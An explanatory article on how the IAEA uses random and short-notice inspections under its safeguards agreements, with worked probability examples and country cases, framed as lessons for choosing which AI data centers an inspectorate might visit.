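# Random and Short-Notice IAEA Inspections, and What They Suggest for Choosing AI Data Centers to Inspect

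## How IAEA inspections work and why they are rationed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organization in Vienna, founded in 1957. Its inspectors, in the field since 1962, check that countries do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, work the agency calls safeguards. The IAEA cannot visit every facility as often as it once tried to, so in many countries it picks some facilities at random, arrives at others with little or no warning, and decides how much to inspect by considering the country as a whole. It bases these choices on a few legal agreements and numbers. No inspectorate exists for AI data centers, the buildings full of specialized chips where companies train and run AI models, but one would also have to choose which declared sites to visit in a given year.

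### What the IAEA checks, and on what authority

The main legal basis for IAEA inspections is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), Article III requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, under an agreement negotiated with the agency. This comprehensive safeguards agreement is based on a 1972 model text, INFCIRC/153. Under it, the country must keep accounts of its nuclear material, report them to the IAEA, and let inspectors check them against the material itself.

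The comparison resembles an auditor's visit to a warehouse. Inspectors read the operator's books, count fuel assemblies, check serial numbers, point radiation detectors at some items and take samples of others. Before they leave, they seal containers and set cameras to keep recording. If the seals are intact at the next visit and the cameras have recorded no movement, inspectors don't have to measure everything again. The IAEA's *Annual Report 2024* lists 1,359 cameras at 231 facilities in 33 states, and about 25,800 seals verified that year.

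The arrangement is weak because inspectors mostly go where the country has told them to look. After the Gulf War of 1991, they found that Iraq, which had a comprehensive agreement, had been running a large secret weapons program alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA responded with the additional protocol, whose model text dates from 1997. A country that brings one into force must also tell the agency about its uranium mines, its fuel-cycle research, its manufacture of items such as centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit these places to look for undeclared activities, under separate notice rules. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's board in June, called these protocols "indispensable" for any assurance about undeclared material.

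With both agreements in force, the IAEA can try to reach what it calls the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities that year. To do so, it must see no sign that anyone diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Without an additional protocol, it can vouch only for the declared material. Even after a country signs the protocol, the evaluation can take years, and the IAEA must draw the conclusion again each year. Japan has received it every year since 2003. Ukraine again did not receive it for 2025 because the war keeps inspectors from verifying certain material.

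States that have the broader conclusion can move to integrated safeguards, a combination of measures from both agreements that the IAEA designs to give the same assurance with less effort, usually through fewer routine inspections. In 2024, 71 of the 75 states with the broader conclusion were under integrated safeguards. A finding about hidden facilities can justify fewer visits to declared ones because of the numbers the IAEA uses to decide how often to inspect.

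### How much material, and how soon

Under INFCIRC/153, the objective of safeguards is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of ..." and the deterrence of diversion through the risk of early detection. The drafters did not define "timely" or "significant". A standing advisory group of technical experts spent several years defining them, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

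A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded. It differs from a critical mass because it allows for losses in processing and manufacture. A bomb can also be made with less than a significant quantity. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, while the significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg. The timeliness goal is the time within which the IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity. It is roughly based on how long a country would need to turn the material into weapon components.

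| Material | Significant quantity | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Spent fuel | 8 kg of the plutonium in it | 3 months |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 1 year |

Separated plutonium needs only days or weeks of work before it can go into a weapon. Plutonium in spent fuel takes longer, because the intensely radioactive fuel assemblies must first be dissolved in a shielded plant to extract it. Natural uranium takes longer still, because it must first be enriched or irradiated in a reactor.

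Japan's stocks illustrate the spent-fuel figure. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's report on safeguards activities in 2025 (2026) lists about 173 tonnes of plutonium and 21,400 tonnes of uranium at the country's commercial power reactors. That is about 8 kg of plutonium per tonne of uranium, or an average of one significant quantity per tonne of fuel. An assembly for a pressurized-water reactor contains about half a tonne, so two missing assemblies would amount to about one significant quantity. A storage pool may hold many hundreds of assemblies.

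These goals once fixed the visiting schedule almost mechanically. Each facility had a physical inventory verification, usually once a year, in which the operator stops, draws up a list of everything on the premises, and inspectors check the list. At a plant that handles loose material such as powder or solution, they also work out the balance:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for.

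The result is rarely zero because of measurement errors, so inspectors have to judge whether it is too large for error to explain. At a reactor, they mostly count, and they try to do it during refueling, while the reactor vessel is open.

One check a year is enough for a one-year goal, but spent fuel has a three-month goal, and every light-water reactor, the most common type, has spent fuel in its pool. Inspectors therefore visited each of these reactors about every three months, making one physical inventory verification and three interim inspections a year. A store of separated plutonium, which has a one-month goal, called for about twelve visits a year. On this schedule, a country with fifty light-water reactors would need two hundred visits a year. The number of visits depended only on what was in each building, so a reactor received four a year whether or not its country had its own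 reprocessing industry.

The broader conclusion lets the IAEA inspect spent fuel less often. The three-month goal for spent fuel assumes that a diverter has a plant ready to extract the plutonium. If the IAEA has good grounds to think that the country has no hidden reprocessing plant, stolen spent fuel is a much slower route to a bomb, and under integrated safeguards the agency has relaxed the goal to a year. A smaller number of random visits can then replace the fixed quarterly ones. This reduction depends entirely on the finding about undeclared activities, so if the agency is wrong about the hidden plant, it is also visiting the declared reactors too seldom.

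### The legal ceiling on inspection effort

Countries that negotiated INFCIRC/153 worried that inspectors would get in the way of their industry, so they wrote limits on routine inspection into the text. Inspection is measured in person-days. A person-day is one inspector with access to a facility for up to eight hours on one day, and a person-year is 300 person-days.

The limits depend on size, which the agreement measures in effective kilograms, a weight adjusted for how useful the material would be in a weapon. For plutonium, effective kilograms are simply kilograms. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment. Natural uranium counts for one ten-thousandth of its weight, so ten tonnes of it come to one effective kilogram. A facility whose stock and yearly throughput both stay within five effective kilograms can expect at most one routine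 inspection a year. For larger ones paragraph 80 sets these maximums, where E is the stock or the yearly throughput in effective kilograms, whichever is greater:

| Facility | Maximum routine inspection per year |
|---|---|
| Reactors and sealed stores | 50 person-days each |
| Other plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5% | 30 × √E person-days, but the cap is never below 450 |
| All other plants | 100 + 0.4 × E person-days |

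A factory that makes 400 tonnes of reactor fuel a year from uranium enriched to 4% has an E of 400,000 kg × 0.04², or 640 effective kilograms. Its cap is 100 + 0.4 × 640, or 356 person-days a year, about one inspector on the premises every day. A plant handling 640 kg of plutonium has the same E but falls under the stricter rule, so its cap is 30 × √640, or about 759 person-days. Because of the square root, a plant handling four times as much plutonium has a cap only twice as high.

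The reactor allowance is a national total, to which each reactor or sealed store contributes 50 person-days. A country with ten reactors thus has a pool of 500 person-days. This matters for choosing sites because paragraph 80 does not require the IAEA to spread those days evenly.

The ceiling for reactors is also far above what the old schedule needed. Four two-day visits by two inspectors take 16 person-days, about a third of the ceiling. The main limits on reactor inspections are money and staff.

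### The workload

In 2024, the most recent year with full figures, the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states, covering 1,388 facilities and other locations and 240,530 significant quantities of nuclear material. Its staff carried out 3,155 verification activities, which took 14,777 days in the field. On average, each location had a little over two verifications and between ten and eleven days of fieldwork that year.

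The number of verifications was somewhat lower in 2025, at nearly 3,000, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), which cites a video the IAEA showed at its symposium in November. Legal coverage hardly changed. The Japanese Nuclear Regulation Authority's summary of the IAEA's Safeguards Statement for 2025 (June 2026) again lists 190 states, of which 138 had both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of those 138, the same number as the year before, and was still evaluating the other 63. It could reach only a partial conclusion for Iran because it had been unable to verify material, including highly enriched uranium, at facilities hit by the military attacks of June 2025, and no method of selecting sites helps when inspectors cannot enter them.

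Most of the IAEA's routine inspection work is concentrated in fewer than half of the states with comprehensive agreements, and within those states at a few kinds of plant. In 2024, 182 states had such agreements, but 99 of them also had small quantities protocols, a simplified arrangement for countries with little or no nuclear material. Most of the routine work is in the remaining 83. Japan's own inspectors, who work alongside the IAEA's, spent 1,954 person-days at 127 facilities in 2025. The 55 commercial reactor facilities took 183 person-days, or just over three each. Three reprocessing facilities took 717, even though Japan's large plant at Rokkasho is still under construction and the older one at Tokai is being dismantled. Reprocessing sites need more inspection because they hold plutonium in forms that are harder to account for than numbered fuel assemblies. This is also true for the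 IAEA, though it may divide its effort differently from Japan's inspectors.

The IAEA's resources have not kept pace with what it has to inspect. Its regular budget for 2024, which also pays for work on nuclear safety, medicine and agriculture, was about €432 million. Kristine Madden, an IAEA safeguards evaluator, writes in *Viewpoint* (2026) that Massimo Aparo, the head of the safeguards department, considers the operating environment more financially strained than ever. Aparo also expects more work, noting in *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States*, the agency's summary of the 2024 results, that the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards continue to rise and that more countries want nuclear power.

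The IAEA could not come close to using all the access that countries have granted it. Paragraph 80 allows up to 50 person-days of inspection at each reactor. At that rate, inspecting 296 reactors would take as many days as the agency's entire field effort in 2024. That would leave no days for the rest of the world's more than 400 power reactors, or for enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing. The comparison is rough because the IAEA's published field days are calendar days, as Aparo specified when he gave *Nuclear Engineering International* the figure for 2023, and a calendar day in the field may be less than a full person-day of inspection. Even a generous allowance for this difference would not change the conclusion.

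## What is random and what is short notice in an inspection

The phrase "random inspection" can mean that the IAEA randomly chose the facility, the date, or the items inspectors check there. People also use it for a visit that comes without warning. An inspection can have any one of these four features without the others, and each makes a different kind of cheating harder.

### Facility, date, items and warning

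Suppose a country has ten similar reactors, and the IAEA can visit three of them between the yearly inventory checks. In January it draws three by lot and writes to their operators with the date of each visit. Only the choice of facility is random. All ten operators had to prepare for a possible visit before the draw, but once the letters go out, the seven who weren't chosen know they won't get one.

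In a country with only one fuel plant, the IAEA can't choose among facilities at random, but it can pick a random week of the year, give the usual notice and check everything in the plant. The operator can't plan a diversion for a time when it expects no inspection, though the notice still gives it some days to put things back in order. The IAEA's glossary defines a "random inspection" as a routine inspection on a randomly chosen date. By that definition, the random choice among ten reactors would not count as one.

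Items can be random even when everyone has known the date for months. At a yearly inventory check, inspectors often measure only a sample from the operator's list, and they draw it by lot so that the operator cannot know which items to leave intact. The glossary gives a formula for the size of the sample:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items, β is the risk the IAEA accepts of missing a diversion, and D is the number of items a diverter would have to falsify to obtain one significant quantity. For example, an operator might replace two of the 600 spent fuel assemblies in a pool with dummies, which would divert about one significant quantity of plutonium. For an even chance of picking at least one dummy, inspectors would have to check 600 × (1 − √0.5), or 176 assemblies. A 90% chance would take 411, and a 20% chance would take 64. The formula assumes that the instruments detect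 every dummy inspectors test.

A visit can also be unannounced without being random. If a plant's reports for March are inconsistent, the IAEA might send inspectors unannounced the next morning to check that month's records. It has chosen the plant, the day and the records for a reason. The operator has no time to prepare, but an operator whose reports are consistent has little reason to expect such a visit. Unannounced visits on the first Monday of every quarter would not be random either, and operators would soon learn the pattern.

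### What the agreements allow

INFCIRC/153 makes advance notice the normal rule. Under paragraph 83, the IAEA must announce a routine inspection at least a week ahead, or at least 24 hours ahead for sealed stores containing plutonium or uranium enriched above 5% and for plants other than reactors that handle such material. An ordinary power reactor therefore gets a week's notice, even though its spent fuel contains plutonium. The notice names the inspectors, the facilities and the period of the visit. If the inspectors are coming from abroad, it also gives the place and time of their arrival.

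Paragraph 84 makes an exception that lets the IAEA carry out "a portion of the routine inspections" without notice, "as a supplementary measure" and "in accordance with the principle of random sampling". The text sets no size for the portion. Unannounced visits count toward the same yearly maximums as announced ones. As on any routine inspection, inspectors can go only to the records and to locations agreed in advance, called strategic points. During the reforms of the 1990s, the IAEA concluded that it already had the authority to make such visits in countries with comprehensive agreements.

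The same paragraph then makes unannounced inspections somewhat more predictable. The IAEA must take account of the operator's schedule and, whenever practicable, tell the country about its general program of announced and unannounced inspections, including their general periods. The more exact the program, the easier the visits are to predict. If a country learns to expect one unannounced visit between April and June, the chance of a visit in any given week starts at about one in thirteen and drops to zero once the visit is over. If the IAEA says only that it will make some unannounced visits during the year, the operator can infer little from a visit in April about whether another will come in May.

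Paragraph 84 deals only with notice, so the IAEA doesn't need it to choose a reactor by lot and then give the full week's warning. But paragraph 82 lets a country ask for consultations if it thinks inspectors are concentrating unduly on particular facilities. A fair lottery will sometimes pick the same reactor twice in a row, so an inspectorate that draws lots should expect such complaints and keep a record of how it made each draw.

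The additional protocol has different rules for complementary access, the visits the IAEA makes to look for undeclared material and activities. The minimum notice is 24 hours. On a site where inspectors are already carrying out an inspection or checking the plant's design, it falls to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. The IAEA must give notice in writing, with its reasons for the visit and the activities it plans. Under the two-hour rule, the operator may have known for a week that inspectors would be on the site that day, but not that they would ask to see a particular workshop.

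Complementary access is short-notice by design, but the protocol restricts how the IAEA chooses where to go. The agency may not check a country's declarations "mechanistically or systematically". It can selectively visit places on nuclear sites, and others such as uranium mines, to make sure that nothing undeclared is there. To visit a factory that makes centrifuge parts or a laboratory without nuclear material, it must have a question or an inconsistency to resolve, so random selection alone would not be enough.

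National law settles some details, such as how long inspectors may have to wait at the gate. Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021* (2021) requires certain facilities to admit IAEA inspectors within two hours, even without advance notice. The two hours run from the inspectors' arrival in the English translation, but from the announcement of the inspection in the German text. If the inspectors call ahead, the period therefore starts earlier under the German text, which carries more weight because English is not an official language in Switzerland. The ordinance also authorizes inspections during normal operating and business hours, so a night visit would be hard to justify at a plant that closes at night.

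How much two hours' notice helps an operator depends on what the operator would need to hide. Spent fuel travels in heavy shielded casks that take far longer than two hours to load, but an operator can alter a record or switch off a machine in minutes.

### Names for the visits

The IAEA uses several names for inspections that combine these features. The table compares these inspections by what the agency chooses at random and how much notice it gives.

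| Type of visit | What the IAEA draws | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Random interim inspection | The facility or the time, between two physical inventory verifications | Varies with what the country and the IAEA have agreed |
| Short-notice random inspection | The date | Typically less than 48 or 24 hours |
| Limited-frequency unannounced access | The timing of a few entries a year to the centrifuge halls of an enrichment plant | Short notice before entry to the halls |
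| Plain unannounced inspection | Possibly nothing, though paragraph 84 calls for random sampling | None before the inspectors arrive |

These names don't reliably describe what happens. The glossary's types of inspection don't include random interim inspection, the main tool at power reactors. The glossary describes limited-frequency unannounced access as securing access "at short notice", even though the name includes "unannounced". The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Facilitating IAEA Verification Activities* (2014) expands SNRI as both "short-notice routine inspection" and "short notice random inspection", which is the usual meaning. A short notice random inspection needs both the random date and the short notice, because a plant that learned of a random date a month ahead could prepare for it as well as for a fixed one.

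### How much surprise survives in practice

Surprising a government is harder than surprising a plant manager. The IAEA's agreements are with governments, and a government that wanted a bomb would probably be directing the plant manager. It also controls the borders, the visas and usually the escorts.

The IAEA can also send only inspectors whom the country has accepted, a step called designation. INFCIRC/153 gives the country 30 days to answer each proposal, and according to the IAEA's guide, most countries accept by not replying. If a country's repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the IAEA's head can take the matter to its board. Designation does little to reduce surprise when a country has accepted many inspectors well in advance. If it has accepted only a few, their movements are easier to follow.

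Visas can also give a country advance notice. Under INFCIRC/153, countries are supposed to issue them as quickly as possible, but an inspector who needs a new visa for each trip reveals the trip by applying. A long-term visa avoids this problem, though border officers will still see the inspector arrive. They won't necessarily know which facility the inspector will visit, and an inspector who is already in the country for another job reveals even less. Choosing the facility at random can therefore preserve some surprise after the government knows about the trip, though little if the country has only one facility.

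The guide describes inspectors arriving at the plant gate with the written notification in hand. This works only if everyone has agreed on the procedure beforehand. Some national laws require a government official to be present at every inspection, and the official may be hours away. At some facilities, a member of the plant's staff now stands in until the official arrives, and several countries have changed their laws to permit unannounced visits. INFCIRC/153 gives countries the right to accompany inspectors, provided that this doesn't delay the inspectors.

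Routine paperwork can cause delays too. One operator asks the IAEA in advance for each inspector's height, weight, shoe size and head size, along with medical and training certificates and a list of equipment. With these details on file, the plant can admit inspectors faster. If it requested them before each visit, the plant would learn of the inspection from the form. Some plants issue a badge that stays valid for as long as the inspector is designated, and some hold field trials to test whether their staff can open the doors in time.

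Operators accept this partly because surprise inspections can replace constant supervision. The guide describes a country where inspectors once had to be present throughout every transfer of spent fuel to dry storage. When a crane broke down, they returned to the office or waited, sometimes for weeks. Cameras, remote monitoring and unannounced inspections later replaced the inspectors' constant presence. The operator reported its transfer schedule electronically and no longer had to wait for an inspector before moving fuel.

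Problems caused by distance are harder to solve by negotiation. Reaching one uranium mine takes a chartered flight, because the nearest town is more than 100 km away and the roads are dangerous in winter. The IAEA typically gives the mine's country more than the 24 hours' notice the additional protocol requires. At a shut-down power plant elsewhere, notice of complementary access came late in the working day, after all the staff had gone home. The IAEA and the national authority agreed that future notices for such places would go out early in the day.

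The COVID-19 pandemic tested the system more severely because many countries made arriving travelers quarantine in 2020 and 2021. Their governments knew days ahead that an inspector had arrived, so the IAEA could no longer conceal roughly when a visit would come. It could still keep its choice of plant secret until quarantine ended and pick items at random once inside.

### When a country refuses access

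A government can also keep inspectors out of some sites altogether, as Iran is doing now. Unannounced inspections had produced results there. In 2023, for example, inspectors on an unannounced visit to the Fordow enrichment plant found an undeclared change to the way centrifuges were connected. Since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025, Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Inspectors have also not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared last year, and the IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about it, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

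The most worrying gap concerns Iran's uranium enriched to as much as 60%. EconoTimes reported in *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) that the IAEA's latest estimate of the stock, 440.9 kg, dates from 13 June 2025, and that the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is. That is about ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of even one within a month, and almost eighteen months have passed since the estimate.

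In September, Iran's government called routine inspections during attacks "materially impracticable", the state broadcaster PressTV reported in *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression* (2026). The danger is real, since a second war that began in February 2026 brought further strikes on nuclear facilities. But in October the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation", Al-Monitor reported in *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

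INFCIRC/153 covers at least part of this dispute. If a country decides that unusual circumstances require extended limits on access, paragraph 76 obliges it and the IAEA to make arrangements promptly so that the agency can still do its job. Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That position rules out the talks in which the two sides could agree on safe access. In June, Grossi had still been confident that inspections were "going to happen", according to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026). At the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

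Iran has allowed inspectors some access, but in the quarter before that meeting they visited only the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). Partial access defeats random selection because the country decides which sites are in the draw. Inspectors learn nothing about Isfahan from their work at Bushehr, however careful it is. If an inspectorate draws a closed site, it should therefore record the refusal as the result of that draw rather than visit the next site on the list.

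The IAEA's glossary lists denied access as a possible anomaly, alongside tampering with seals and significant differences in the nuclear accounts. A refusal therefore gives the agency grounds to report it to its board and withhold a favorable conclusion. Refusing may still suit a country with something to hide, because the IAEA can report the refusal but not what inspectors would have found.

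## Random interim inspections among similar reactors

Choosing facilities at random makes most sense in a country with many of the same kind, and power reactors are the main example. Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA still does a physical inventory verification at each reactor every year. It does random interim inspections at a few reactors drawn by lot, instead of the three interim inspections that every reactor received under the old schedule.

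### Gruemm's doubts

Hans Gruemm, in *L'application de garanties au cycle du combustible* (1984), reported a suggestion to inspect a random sample of reactors, as inspectors already did with nuclear material. Inspectors would arrive unexpectedly at the chosen reactors, and the fear of such a visit would make up for the canceled inspections at the others. In 1983, the IAEA had enough staff for only about half of the routine inspection it had planned, so it badly needed to save effort.

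Gruemm, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, doubted that the visits would surprise anyone, since a visa application or a request for an escort could give them away. He worried more that a surprise visit would be a poor inspection, because operators need time to bring their records up to date and inspectors can check the fuel in a reactor's core only when the lid is off. INFCIRC/153 also requires the IAEA to reach a conclusion about every material balance area, the unit for which an operator keeps nuclear accounts, so the agency couldn't ignore the reactors it hadn't selected.

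He also expected the gain to be small. Only seven countries had more than five power plants of the same type under safeguards, and these plants accounted for about 19% of the planned inspection effort. Halving that effort would save 9.5% of the plan. But the IAEA was carrying out only about half of its plan, so the actual saving would be about 5%.

Equal treatment was a further problem. The IAEA used the same approach and planned the same effort at comparable facilities everywhere, which Gruemm saw as a transparent way to avoid discriminating between countries. Anyone who wants to inspect some reactors less than others has to explain why this is fair. A lottery is fair in the sense that every reactor in the draw has the same chance of a visit. Jurors are also chosen at random, and few people think that unfair.

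This reply holds only for reactors in the same draw. A country with one reactor has no group to draw from, so its reactor may receive more visits than an identical one in another country. Unequal inspection effort between countries needs a separate justification. As of 2014, the IAEA had put customized national plans into practice only in countries under integrated safeguards (IAEA 2014).

Keeping the yearly verification addresses most of Gruemm's other objections, because inspectors still check every inventory on a planned date, when the records are ready and the reactor is open. Only the visits in between are random, and these can be useful even when the reactor is closed.

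The IAEA took about twenty years to adopt the idea widely. Sanborn and Lu, in *A Review of Existing Model of No-Notice Randomized Inspection*, describe two meetings of consultants that the IAEA held during that time. Consultants at the 1984 meeting supported further tests of choosing facilities at random. Those at the 1991 meeting accepted the technical case but raised practical problems, such as how to keep the inspection plan confidential, how the scheme would affect inspectors' morale, and what to report about a facility that nobody had visited. Yearly verification largely solves the reporting problem, because the IAEA has results from every reactor each year.

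### How a draw works

The IAEA first has to decide which reactors to group together for random selection. Visits to reactors in the same group should involve the same checks and take about as long, and the reactors should hold the same kind of material. Some light-water reactors use mixed-oxide fuel (MOX), which contains plutonium, and fresh MOX has a one-month timeliness goal. Japan brought reactors without MOX under integrated safeguards in 2004 and those with it in 2005. A reactor that has stopped producing electricity still belongs in the group if it has spent fuel in its pool.

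The IAEA then chooses how often to draw reactors at random and how many to visit each time. Drawing every quarter, rather than once in January for the whole year, means that a single leak would reveal only one quarter's visits. The number of visits depends on the budget and on the chance of a visit that the IAEA wants each reactor to face.

The more notice a violator gets, the more it can conceal before inspectors arrive. With a week's warning, a country could replace missing fuel at the selected reactor with fuel borrowed from one the IAEA had not selected. Fresh fuel is the easiest to borrow because it doesn't need the heavy shielded casks that spent fuel does. Shorter notice makes borrowing harder, as does visiting several reactors on the same day.

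On site, inspectors go through the records, seals and camera recordings and check some of the fuel in the pool. Measurements by STUK, Finland's nuclear regulator, give an idea of how quickly fuel can be checked. *Implementing nuclear non-proliferation in Finland* (Hämäläinen and Karhu, 2008) reports that STUK verified 235 spent fuel assemblies at the Loviisa power plant on two days in April 2007, using a gamma-ray detector. In November, using an instrument that also counts neutrons, it measured 18 in two days. If two assemblies in a pool of 600 were dummies, a two-day visit would have about a 63% chance of checking at least one of them at the faster pace, and about a 6% chance at the slower pace.

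Between visits, the IAEA depends on its seals and cameras. In the 1980s, inspectors came every quarter partly because the cameras needed new film every three months. Better cameras have removed that need, but they can still fail. An internal IAEA audit of May 2005, which Henry Sokolski cites in *IAEA Inspections and Safegaurds*, found 12 camera blackouts of more than 30 hours over six years. The IAEA learned of them only when inspectors came to download the recordings, as they had to do every 90 days. If a reactor can go a year without a visit, a failure could go unnoticed for much longer unless the equipment reports it remotely. By 2022, the IAEA had access to more than 1,790 remote data streams from 32 countries.

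### The chance of drawing the right reactor

Suppose a country has N similar reactors, m of them have something to hide, and the IAEA draws n for a visit. Write C(N, n) for the number of ways to choose n reactors from N. All of these draws are equally likely. A draw misses every violation if all n reactors come from the N − m that have nothing to hide, which can happen in C(N − m, n) ways. The chance of drawing at least one violating reactor is therefore

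P = 1 − C(N − m, n) / C(N, n)

For a single violating reactor, this comes to n/N.

If a country has 20 reactors and the IAEA draws four each quarter, a reactor with a violation has a 4/20, or 20%, chance of being drawn in a given quarter. The chance of missing it in four independent quarterly draws is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the chance of drawing it at least once in the year is about 59%. This assumes the violation lasts all year, and the chance is lower for a shorter one.

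If three reactors have violations, the IAEA has about a 49% chance of selecting none of them in one quarter (C(17, 4)/C(20, 4) = 2,380/4,845). Its chance of selecting at least one is about 51% in one quarter and about 94% over four quarters.

This plan requires 20 yearly verifications and 16 random visits, or 36 visits in all, compared with 80 under the old schedule. The table shows how the chances change if the IAEA draws more or fewer reactors.

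| Reactors drawn each quarter | Visits per year, with verifications | One violating reactor, one quarter | One violating reactor, four quarters | Three violating reactors, one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | 10% | 34% | 28% |
| 4 | 36 | 20% | 59% | 51% |
| 6 | 44 | 30% | 76% | 68% |
| 10 | 60 | 50% | 94% | 89% |

Random visits are much better at exposing a scheme that involves several reactors than one confined to a single site. But a country that wants plutonium for one bomb needs only one site. Two assemblies from one pool contain about a significant quantity, and taking them from different reactors would only increase the risk that inspectors visit one of those reactors. To have a 90% chance of selecting a particular reactor in a given quarter, the IAEA would have to visit 18 of the 20. With the yearly verifications, that would be 92 visits a year, 12 more than on the old schedule.

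Inspectors who reach the right reactor may also miss the dummies. If they check enough assemblies for an even chance of finding one, the chance of detection in one quarter is 20% × 50%, or 10%. Over four quarters it is about 34%, again assuming that the dummies stay in place. Visiting more reactors and checking fewer assemblies at each would not necessarily be better. Part of the effort of a visit is fixed, because inspectors have to travel and calibrate their instruments however many assemblies they measure. Sanborn and Lu's review covers a 1988 analysis by J. T. Markin, which found that when part of the effort is fixed in this way, inspecting a random selection of facilities gives a higher chance of detection than verifying all of them. Randomly dividing the same effort among all the facilities brought no such gain.

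#### Why a visited reactor must stay in the draw

Taking a reactor out of the draw once inspectors have visited it would spread the visits across more reactors. In the example, the IAEA would reach 16 different reactors in the year, and a given reactor's chance of at least one random visit would rise from 59% to 80%. An operator might also find it fairer not to be drawn again after a visit.

If inspectors left the reactors they had already visited out of the draw for the rest of the year, the operators of those reactors would know that no random visit could come until the following year. By the start of the fourth quarter, 12 of the 20 reactors would be in this position, and a government that controlled them all could choose any of the 12 for a diversion. If every reactor goes back into the draw, each still has a 20% chance of a visit in the fourth quarter, whatever happened earlier.

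Random selection spreads visits unevenly. In an average year, about eight of the 20 reactors would get no random visit, another eight would get one, and three or four would get two or more. An inspectorate could even this out by giving reactors it has not visited recently a higher chance of selection, but those it has just visited must still face a chance high enough to deter cheating.

The same reasoning applies within a quarter. If the IAEA always drew exactly four reactors and finished the visits in February, every operator could expect no more random inspections until April. The IAEA could avoid this by holding back some visits until late in the quarter or by varying the number of reactors it draws.

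### Practice in Japan, Canada and Europe

Japan was the first country with a large nuclear industry to move to integrated safeguards, in September 2004. It first applied them to light-water reactors without MOX, research reactors and spent fuel stores, and extended them to every facility in January 2011. According to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019), the new approaches actively use short-notice random inspections, and Japan held rehearsals before the approaches took effect.

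The change has reduced the IAEA's fieldwork, especially at light-water reactors and uranium fuel plants. It has also moved some of the burden to the government and the operators, who have to be ready for an inspection at any time. Some of Japan's nuclear safety inspectors, who already work in regional offices, occasionally fill in as safeguards inspectors at short-notice visits. This reduces the delay from waiting for an official to travel from Tokyo.

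Canada's power reactors pose a different problem because operators refuel them while they are running. Fuel moves throughout the year, and inspectors have no regular refueling shutdown when they can look into an open core. By 1990, the IAEA was investigating short-notice random inspections at these reactors.

A four-year trial, also in Canada and reported in 1987, dealt with borrowing. Inspectors checked fresh uranium at nearly the same time at many reactors and at four plants that handled uranium in loose form, so that nobody could move material from one site to another and have it counted twice. Where the dates could not be matched, unannounced inspections helped guard against borrowing. Coordinating the checks took eight extra inspection days a year, compared with the 250 to 1,000 days needed to verify every transfer between the plants. The trial did not cover spent fuel, so it doesn't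 show that yearly checks are enough for reactor pools.

The change at a small number of reactors is clearest in Finland. In 2007, the last year of the old system, inspectors from the IAEA, the European Commission and STUK made four rounds of routine visits to each of the country's two nuclear power plants, Loviisa and Olkiluoto, which had two reactors each. They also checked the reactor cores during refueling. That December, the IAEA told STUK about its plans for integrated safeguards. It expected to make fewer inspections overall, with one to three a year unannounced in a country with facilities like Finland's.

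This is the closest thing to a published selection rate. If each unannounced inspection is equally likely to go to either of the two power plants, a given plant has a 50% chance of being inspected at least once in a year with one inspection, and an 87.5% chance in a year with three. The real chances are probably somewhat lower, because the IAEA can also inspect Finland's research reactor and its small users of nuclear material.

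Slovenia has only one nuclear power plant, so inspectors have no group of similar reactors to choose from at random. Integrated safeguards began there in September 2005, but the number of international inspections has stayed fairly stable, mostly between six and ten a year, as Češarek reports in *Safeguards-Related Activities in Slovenia since 2000*. Inspections tend to be more frequent in years when the plant shuts down for refueling. In 2010, integrated safeguards spread to all EU countries without nuclear weapons that had significant nuclear activities, but the benefit of choosing facilities at random depends on how many similar ones each country has.

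The IAEA doesn't publish how many reactors it draws in each country. INFCIRC/153 restricts what it may publish about a country's nuclear activities. Secrecy is also useful, because operators who knew the yearly total could tell when inspections were over for the year, and a low published rate might deter nobody. But a government sees every inspector who arrives, so it can estimate the rate after a few years. It is more important for the IAEA to keep secret which reactors it has drawn. The calculations above assume only that a violator doesn't know the result of the draw, so they still hold if the rate becomes known.

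### How much inspection effort this saves

In the example, random selection cuts the number of visits by 55%, but the saving for the IAEA as a whole is far smaller. In a 2004 article, C. Xerri and H. Nackaerts put the saving in person-days from integrated safeguards at about 5% overall and about 20% for reactors and plants that make low-enriched uranium fuel. These figures are consistent if such facilities take about a quarter of all inspection effort. Much of the rest goes to plants that handle plutonium or enrich uranium, where inspectors can't rely as much on random selection.

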